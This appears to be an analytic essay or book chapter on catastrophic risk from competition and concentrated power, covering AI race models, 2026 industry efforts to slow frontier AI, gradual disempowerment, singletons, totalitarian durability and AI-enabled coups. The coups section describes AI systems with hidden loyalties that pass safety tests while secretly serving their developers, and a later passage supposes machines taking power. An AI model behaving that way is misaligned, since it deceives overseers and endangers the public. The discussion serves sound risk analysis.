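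Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, calls his programme "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin and Bostrom differ mainly in what they expect defences to achieve. Bostrom thinks defences cannot be a general solution, because for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, a defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or even impossible. If a weapon of that kind became easy to make, the world would stay vulnerable for as long as people knew how to make it.

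One argument for faster technological progress is that it would shorten the wait for defences. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twenty, with a 5% chance of devastation in each year between. The total chance is about 40%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the gap would shrink to five years and the chance to about 23%. But delaying only the weapon by five years would reduce the risk by the same amount and give institutions more time to prepare. Speeding up all technology is therefore a second-best policy, for cases where nobody can tell the weapon from the defence in advance.

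Nielsen's main concern is who would pay for defences. Buterin emphasises that markets should reward protective technology, but Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people who have not paid for it, so companies supply too little. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that harm third parties. An AI company might pay for the harm its models cause, including openly released ones, though he notes that open models may also bring large benefits to people who never pay for them. Taxing past harm would not be enough for catastrophic risks. The government would have to charge for future damage, as with a carbon tax. To set the rate, it would need to estimate the danger, and Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether that danger is growing.

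## Races and long-run competition between independent actors

Competition can cause a catastrophe that none of the competitors wants. In a race, developers neglect precautions because a rival might otherwise finish first. Over much longer periods, competition can work like natural selection, so that anyone who spends resources on something other than growth gradually shrinks relative to the others. Air filters and police offer little protection against these risks, because the participants are companies and states following ordinary incentives. Centralised control might help, since a sole developer has nobody to race and a world authority could change the rules of competition. But independent competitors may also be able to restrain themselves.

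### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

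A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

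Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Suppose all the teams have safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. Its chance of winning is about 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

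*s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they reduce the expected harm from a team's carelessness without reducing the expected gain. A team in a field of five, for example, will probably lose, and a losing team's carelessness does no harm.

With μ = 1 and enmity 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. The paper's formulas give these results for μ = 1:

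| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the danger is greater when teams know their own capabilities or those of their rivals. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, sometimes by more than removing three teams does.

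Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. Suppose μ is 5, so skill matters much more, while enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster then falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If the teams knew one another's capabilities, adding teams would instead raise the chance, from about 10% with two to about 22% with five.

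In the any-failure formula from the first section, each holder's chance of failure stayed the same however many holders there were. Here only the winner can fail, but its chance of failing usually rises with the number of rivals. In this model, a sole team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions and its risk is zero. That result is unrealistic because the model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. A real monopolist might not know how to make its AI safe, or might misuse an AI that worked perfectly.

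Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which a later section considers. They also suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

### Repeated races and hidden progress

The teams in that model choose their precautions once, whereas real developers build one system after another and can respond to their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The most worrying races may therefore be those in which the risk is serious for the world but too low to stop the firms.

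Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this secrecy as a delay between when a firm develops capabilities and when they become visible to others and start to produce profits and risk.

This is consistent with the earlier result that ignorance is safer, because Armstrong and colleagues were describing a single race without an agreement, in which a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Firms that have agreed to slow down need to check whether the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy could interfere with building trust.

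*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three influences on a firm's decision to race. Firms care less about the distant future, they don't bear all the harm that a disaster would cause, and they want to beat their competitors. If one firm did all the development, it would have no competitors to beat. But it would still discount the future, and a disaster would still mostly harm people outside the firm.

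### Races between states

Some people want the United States to build superintelligence before China does because they expect the first state to have it to gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but it would be hard to conceal the electricity, equipment and people involved. Or the rival might expect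 to win, which would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could not keep up by stealing the research.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the system. For one state to gain a decisive advantage, AI would probably have to improve so quickly that rivals could not catch up or intervene. Researchers would then have very little time to develop ways to control it. The third danger, discussed in the next section, is that whoever controlled a successful project could overpower the rest of their own country.

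Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, which uses invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

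Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better if *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold is low largely because winning alone is worth only 2. A government that expected to control superintelligence might value winning alone at 9, and it would then need *q* to be greater than 50%. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that disagree about how dangerous winning would be may therefore disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

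In another of their examples, a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control and threatening human survival, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will go ahead. If it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control, it will build the system. An agreement that reduced the chance of China going ahead to less than 10% would reverse the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not accept falling behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

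Any such agreement needs verification. Katzke and Futerman think this is achievable because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Later events make that harder to believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If companies use the models they sell to develop more powerful ones, inspectors would have to separate dangerous research from ordinary business.

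### Competing on safety

Competition might also make developers more careful. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One company publishes a safety technique and others adopt it, or a responsible practice attracts staff and competitors copy it. Amodei asks people who joined Anthropic because of one of its practices to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

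In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a reputation for safety would reduce what a team loses by taking precautions if it attracted staff and customers. If it attracted enough of them to make up for the lost time, no team would have a reason to cut corners, however many teams there were. But recruits and customers can only reward the precautions they know about, and they may notice a published safety policy more readily than an extra month of internal testing. The evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers is also thin, since it consists largely of Amodei's account of his own company's recruitment.

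Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He accepts that a company can have some of the same influence without leading, which weakens the case for staying in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still woefully inadequate.

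### The attempts to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry were saying that no company could safely slow down alone. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

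In September Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, meaning how well AI systems follow human intentions and values. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

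Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to the essay on the day it appeared, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Others distrusted a plan from the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an outright race was dangerous but questioned whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

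Less than a week after the essay, four people who paid for chatbot subscriptions sued the companies. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. They objected to private coordination between competitors but, as Huamani reports, not to a company slowing down by itself for safety. They also did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

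The lawsuit shows how antitrust law can get in the way of a remedy that follows from the race models. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, but if it agrees with its competitors to slow down together, they may face a claim of collusion. The plaintiffs still have a serious point, because companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on improving their products, and customers would find it hard to tell whether the safety concern was real. A legal requirement that applied to every company would avoid much of this problem.

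The US government preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). But some contact continued, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

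On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft, and was not responding to an incident. It said it might extend the delay. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for slowing down, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

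Delaying the training run by six weeks may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

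Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All of these delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm that group's forecasts.

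The forecasts measure only time, but Anthropic could reduce the risk by making its weights harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. Still, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Merging every American company into one would not end the race with those states.

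### Selection without a finish line

Unlike a race, which ends when somebody wins, selection continues for as long as there are competitors. This continuing selection is the danger behind Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, which he supported with reasoning he considered suggestive, not a proof.

Evolution on Earth led from simple organisms to human beings, but this one case is weak evidence of where evolution usually leads, for the same reason that humanity's long survival is little reassurance. Human evolution now seems to have stopped only because a human generation takes about fifteen years or more. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also predict which traits would succeed and adopt them immediately.

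In such a world, the activities we value might not be the most productive. Humans probably enjoy play because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that play, or even consciousness, will be useful to future minds. Bostrom calls those who spend some of their resources on less productive activities "hobbyists". If play and consciousness are not useful, hobbyists who keep them will grow more slowly than their competitors.

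Hobbyists might lose in relative or absolute terms. Suppose they start with half of all resources and grow by 1% a year, while their competitors grow by 2%. After 500 years the hobbyists own only about 0.7% of the total, which is a relative loss, but they are about 145 times richer than when they started. If their competitors can take what the hobbyists own, the loss becomes absolute and the hobbyists may die out.

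A society could try to prevent this by steering selection, for instance by taxing everyone else to support the hobbyists. But it would grow more slowly than a society without the tax and eventually lose out to it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton might be able to steer selection successfully.

Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. Settlers who reach a new star system can stay and enjoy it, or use its resources to send out more ships. Nobody can travel faster than light, so those who stay for long can't catch up with the leaders. After many rounds, the settlers at the frontier will be descendants of those who did most to keep moving, whatever the original civilisation cared about. Bostrom worries that such a race could use up the resources that a good future would need.

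Hanson's model is about behaviour at the frontier, and people far behind it might live quite differently if enough resources remained. The larger problem is that a rule against wasteful expansion would have to exist before the first ships left, because it might be impossible to overtake them afterwards.

### How secure are property rights?

Secure property rights would weaken Bostrom's argument, because hobbyists who could keep what they owned would not die out. Bostrom accepts this but thinks it would be hard to enforce those rights almost perfectly across cosmic distances. He adds that even a relative decline of the hobbyists could count as a whimper if types without value came to control most of the resources. People who care mainly that good lives continue may find that less alarming than people who want to fill the universe with such lives.

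Hobbyists might not even have to fall behind. A mind that loves music could invest everything for a thousand years and start listening afterwards. This would work if growth ended at a definite time, perhaps because all the resources had owners. Otherwise, selection would favour minds that kept putting the music off. In Hanson's race there might also be much less left to enjoy by the end.

Property rights also have to be enforced on Earth, and hobbyists who own 0.7% of the world's resources may have little influence over whoever enforces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most people could end up in a similar position without space settlement or a sudden takeover by a machine.

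"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human beings. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business, and a state that keeps human decision-makers may fall behind its rivals. People would still have votes and legal rights, but the institutions that uphold those rights would depend less on people.

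People's losses of influence in different parts of society could reinforce each other. Companies that earned profits with few workers could use the money to influence politics, and AI-written media could shape what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control over their future this way even if no AI system tried to seize power.

People could share ownership of AI and use it to defend their interests, much as pensioners still have income and political power though they no longer work. However, pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and those workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how well pensioners' rights would hold in a society that needed hardly any human labour. A falling share of wages in national income might be an early warning, but it wouldn't show that people had lost political control.

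### Agreements without a singleton

Bostrom's last step, from the need for coordination to the need for a singleton, is also open to challenge. States have sometimes restrained themselves without a common government. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

Whether such an agreement could steer selection depends on how quickly a holdout could grow. A coalition with 99% of the world's resources might grow by 1% a year because it supports its hobbyists, while a holdout with the other 1% grows by 2%. The holdout would need about 470 years to catch up, leaving the coalition plenty of time for persuasion, trade restrictions or force. If machine minds allowed the coalition to grow by 50% a year and the holdout by 100%, the holdout would catch up in about 16 years. Independent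 states could probably manage the first case if they could see what the holdout was doing. The second case would require a much faster response and much stricter enforcement.

The difference between an agreement and a singleton is also not entirely clear. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a singleton could consist of global norms that include effective means of enforcement. A treaty strong enough to control selection permanently might therefore count as a singleton, even without a world government. On that reading, Bostrom's conclusion is easier to accept but less informative about how much power anyone would need to hold.

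Competition also has benefits that any attempt to steer it might sacrifice. It produced human beings and their capacity for love and play. It rewards useful inventions and lets people leave a bad employer or country for a better one. In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom considered whether art and humour might survive because they advertise their makers' abilities, but he feared that future minds would find more efficient ways to prove what they could do. Either outcome seems possible, so his argument is a reason to watch for harmful selection but doesn't show that unrestrained competition must end badly. A singleton could also favour the wrong traits, and it would have no competitors to reveal its mistake.

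A singleton would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment either. With no rivals to outcompete it, it could keep people in jobs and public office even when machines were more efficient. But its rulers might not need the people they governed for labour, taxes or defence, and citizens who wanted to resist could not turn to another state for help.

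## When a few people hold decisive power

A singleton could stop races and steer harmful selection, but no outside power could correct its rulers if they governed badly. If nobody inside could remove them either, the singleton would itself be an existential catastrophe, usually of the kind Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks from AI. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the evidence on how such regimes end comes from dictatorships in single countries. What ended those dictatorships might not work against a world regime with much better technology.

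### What a singleton would solve and what it would lose

In his 2006 note on singletons, Bostrom names four problems that a good singleton could solve: arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, evolution towards beings that lack anything we value, and extreme inequality. Such inequality could arise if a state, an elite or a single person gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might then form a singleton anyway, but Bostrom argues that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

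Nick Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The recent trend is less clear. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. In a world of many states, a badly governed country may fall behind its competitors, lose people through emigration or be invaded. It may also adopt technology from abroad, and its people may see flourishing societies elsewhere and demand the same. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it to reduce this danger. Creating a singleton by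 force could also start a terrible war, though he notes that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

The checks on bad government in a world where power is divided are often slow and violent. Removing the Nazi regime took a world war, and many bad governments have lasted for decades alongside much better ones. Still, these checks have worked often enough that losing them would be serious.

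Another worry is that great power would change whoever held it. Some critics of a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or vote them out. Someone who no longer needed anybody would be free of these pressures. The position would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

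This is plausible, but past rulers all needed soldiers and officials, so we cannot tell from history how a ruler who needed nobody would behave. The critics also think it would be wrong even for a kind ruler to take such power, because everyone else would live at that ruler's mercy. Bostrom's classes leave this objection out, because by his definition a benevolent seizure of power that left humanity with excellent prospects would not be an existential catastrophe.

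### What has ended dictatorships

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of a lasting world tyranny in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By totalitarian regimes he means those that tried to remake human behaviour through terror, an official ideology and control of the economy. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. (Ordinary authoritarian governments, which have less ambitious aims, have lasted much better.)

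Caplan quotes George Orwell's novel *1984*, which lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, popular revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and the loss of its will to govern. Nazi Germany fell to conquest. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive policy, so Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars.

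Caplan thinks the leaders of the Soviet Union and China lost the will to govern as their predecessors had. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Reforms came under their successors, when conditions were comparatively good. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms later grew beyond his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Crowds helped bring down the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, but Gorbachev had made this much easier by refusing to send troops.

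Caplan thinks the successors changed course mainly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. North Korea has so far avoided this. The Kim family has passed on power twice, and the country's nuclear weapons would make an invasion extremely dangerous.

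All this rests on very few cases, as Caplan acknowledges. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation because the events were so closely connected. The cases show that misery alone does not bring down a regime, but they are much weaker evidence that a determined regime could last for centuries.

### How technology could protect a regime

The table sets the main causes of failure beside the technologies or political changes that might remove them.

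| Threat to the regime | Historical example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Deng follows Mao | Longer lives for leaders, or AI that keeps their goals |
| Doubt within the ruling party | Gorbachev's reforms | Brain scans or genetic tests for officials |
| Soldiers refuse orders | The Moscow coup of August 1991 | AI that does the soldiers' work |
| Popular revolt | Eastern Europe in 1989 | Surveillance, or drugs that make people docile |
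| Foreign conquest or example | The defeat of Nazi Germany | A world government |

Caplan doubts that surveillance technology would make totalitarian regimes last much longer, because they could already control the public. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime was that a secret sceptic would rise to the top, so Caplan worries more about brain scans that could expose such people, genetic screening that could keep them from being born, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. He thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition.

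Technology can also weaken a regime. Caplan mentions the fax machines and photocopiers that helped people in communist countries to organise, and Bostrom thinks cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

How long a regime lasts can depend heavily on succession. If each leader rules for 25 years and each change of leader has a 10% chance of producing a reformer who ends the regime, the regime has a 1.5% chance of surviving 1,000 years, or 40 successions. If screening cuts the risk at each succession to 0.1%, its chance of lasting that long rises to 96%. Over a million years, however, there would be 40,000 successions, and the regime would almost certainly fall.

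AI might remove the need for succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human mental work could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. People grow old and change their minds, and their children may disagree with them. An AI system's goals could be stored digitally, in many copies used to correct each other's errors. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two were corrupted would be about three in a million. The systems could also apply the goals to new situations and consult a faithful simulation of the people who chose them.

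Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and allowed it to defend itself. They do not forecast that anyone will build one. Such an institution could also have good goals, since the same methods could preserve a constitution that protected everyone's freedom.

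### Taking power with AI

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would weaken the institutions that now prevent this.

AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If 20 copies of one AI system with the same 80% chance of obeying replace the commanders, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey rises to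 close to 80%.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers and governments to adopt and enforce rules that prevent AI systems from helping anyone seize power unlawfully. A system that reliably refused orders to help with this would be a better safeguard than the 20 commanders. But people would have to decide which orders were unlawful. A president who could rewrite the system's rules could also stop it from refusing, so the safeguard works only if no official can change those rules alone.

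The second danger is a hidden loyalty. The leaders of an AI project might train a system that appears to serve its users and passes its safety tests, but secretly serves the leaders. If governments and armies then relied on that system, the leaders could have great influence over institutions that had never agreed to obey them. The system might also pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped build.

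Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical government work from several suppliers. If each supplier's system has an independent 1% chance of a hidden loyalty, using three suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least one system is disloyal to about 3%, but lowers the chance that all of them are to one in a million. Using several suppliers therefore helps if two loyal systems can contain a disloyal one, but not if any of the three could do decisive damage alone. The chances also might not be independent, because suppliers that trained their systems on one another's outputs might share a flaw.

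The third danger is exclusive access: a few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the most capable systems for planning, persuasion, weapons development or cyber operations. Overseers without comparable help might not understand what these people were doing in time to stop them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the systems with several independent groups and telling overseers what the systems can do.

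Giving overseers access to a dangerous system could reduce the danger of a coup without adding much to the danger of terrorism, as long as none of them leaked it. The case for restricting access to dangerous technology applies much less to a small group of overseers than to the public. If one holder in a million would commit mass murder, a thousand additional overseers would raise the chance of an attack by about 0.1 percentage points, while publishing the system for millions of people would raise it far more.

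A coup in one country would still leave the rest of the world outside the regime. Caplan thought it highly implausible that a country could keep a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to itself long enough to rearrange world politics, because modern communications would spread it. The narrow gaps between today's leading AI companies support his view, but if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it did in 2008.

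### Long misrule and permanent misrule

A regime could last far longer than any in history without being permanent. A permanent regime would have to control or exclude every possible rival, including any settlements in space. Its goals would also have to survive every change of leader and every upgrade of its machines. Its rulers would have to stay united, and the system would have to survive natural disasters and its own mistakes. Even a small constant chance of failure would eventually end it, so that chance would have to fall towards zero over time.

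Totalitarian governments have been bad at noticing their mistakes. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news. They could be very effective once they took a problem seriously, as when Stalin's government developed nuclear weapons remarkably fast. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule makes other disasters more likely to come as a surprise, which adds to the harm it does. Some of these disasters could end the regime, but they could also kill the people it ruled.

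Honest AI advisers might give a dictator the warnings that frightened officials would withhold. But the dictator would have to trust machines that understood the state better than any human did. If the machines' goals turned out to differ from the dictator's, the dictator would lose power, probably to the machines rather than the public.

Even some people who take the argument for permanence seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls this idea one of the weakest points in his case and describes his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* explains the mechanism in much more detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

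We think the evidence supports the weaker claim that advanced technology could remove most of the known causes of a regime's fall, so a world dictatorship might last much longer than past dictatorships. That may make it an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, though not under Bostrom's if humanity later recovered fully.

### Would a democratic world government be safer?

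A democratic world republic would begin with elections, courts and a free press, so its rulers could not do as they liked. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that such a republic might protect people from a totalitarian world government better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, since he expects major steps towards one to happen democratically or not at all. But there would still be at least a modest chance that it then became totalitarian, with no free countries left outside.

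The chance of recovery can matter more than the chance of failure. Suppose in a world of many countries, each democracy has a 1% chance per year of becoming a dictatorship, and each dictatorship has a 2% chance per year of becoming a democracy. In the long run about a third of countries will be dictatorships, but any of them can still become a democracy. Now suppose a single world democracy is ten times more reliable, with a 0.1% annual chance of becoming a dictatorship, but can never recover. It has a 63% chance of becoming a dictatorship within 1,000 years, and will certainly become one eventually.

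This calculation assumes that recovery is impossible and that the chance of failure never falls, but a good constitution might make recovery possible and reduce the chance of failure over time. A world republic could divide its police and armed forces between regions, limit terms of office and protect a right to leave the union. These measures would preserve some of the correctives that Bostrom feared losing. But they would also slow the republic's response to an engineered pandemic or a runaway arms race, and a region strong enough to resist a tyrant could also refuse to follow a necessary safety rule.

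Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more at 5%, though he described his probabilities as guesses. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall during that time, and rose to 25% if the number fell to one. He also thought that cheap genetic screening for personality would raise the figure to 10% under extensive government regulation, but lower it to 3% if parents kept the right to decide for themselves.

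Caplan's figures do not fit well together. He puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 5% overall and 25% if a single world state forms, which implies at most a 20% chance that such a state will form. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If he thought it 60% likely, his overall figure should have been at least 15%.

The estimates still help show how large the benefits of a world government would have to be. At 10% per century, the low end of the range that Bostrom called typical, existential risk over ten centuries would be about 65%. A world government that halved the risk in each century would reduce the total to 40%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Caplan's figures suggest that it would raise the chance of a very long tyranny by almost the same amount. The case for the exchange would then depend on whether a tyranny of 1,000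 years or more is as bad as extinction, and Caplan suggests that an eternal one might be worse.

Caplan also fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the reason for creating a world government. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise perish, but thinks history shows that moderation and inaction are underrated. His example is poverty, which many countries escaped through gradual growth while some that waged "total war" on it starved. This is good evidence about economic policy but much weaker evidence about engineered diseases, because humanity could not try again after extinction as a country can after mishandling its economy.

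### The number of holders and the checks on them

Dividing power among several people or groups does not always protect everyone else. In *1984*, three totalitarian states rule the world and fight a permanent war that helps each control its own people. Caplan thinks such a world could be almost as stable as a single tyranny, because none of its rulers would see a freer or richer society abroad. Several AI companies could also obey one president or agree to act together. Independent holders of power reduce the danger only if at least one of them is willing and able to stop the others.

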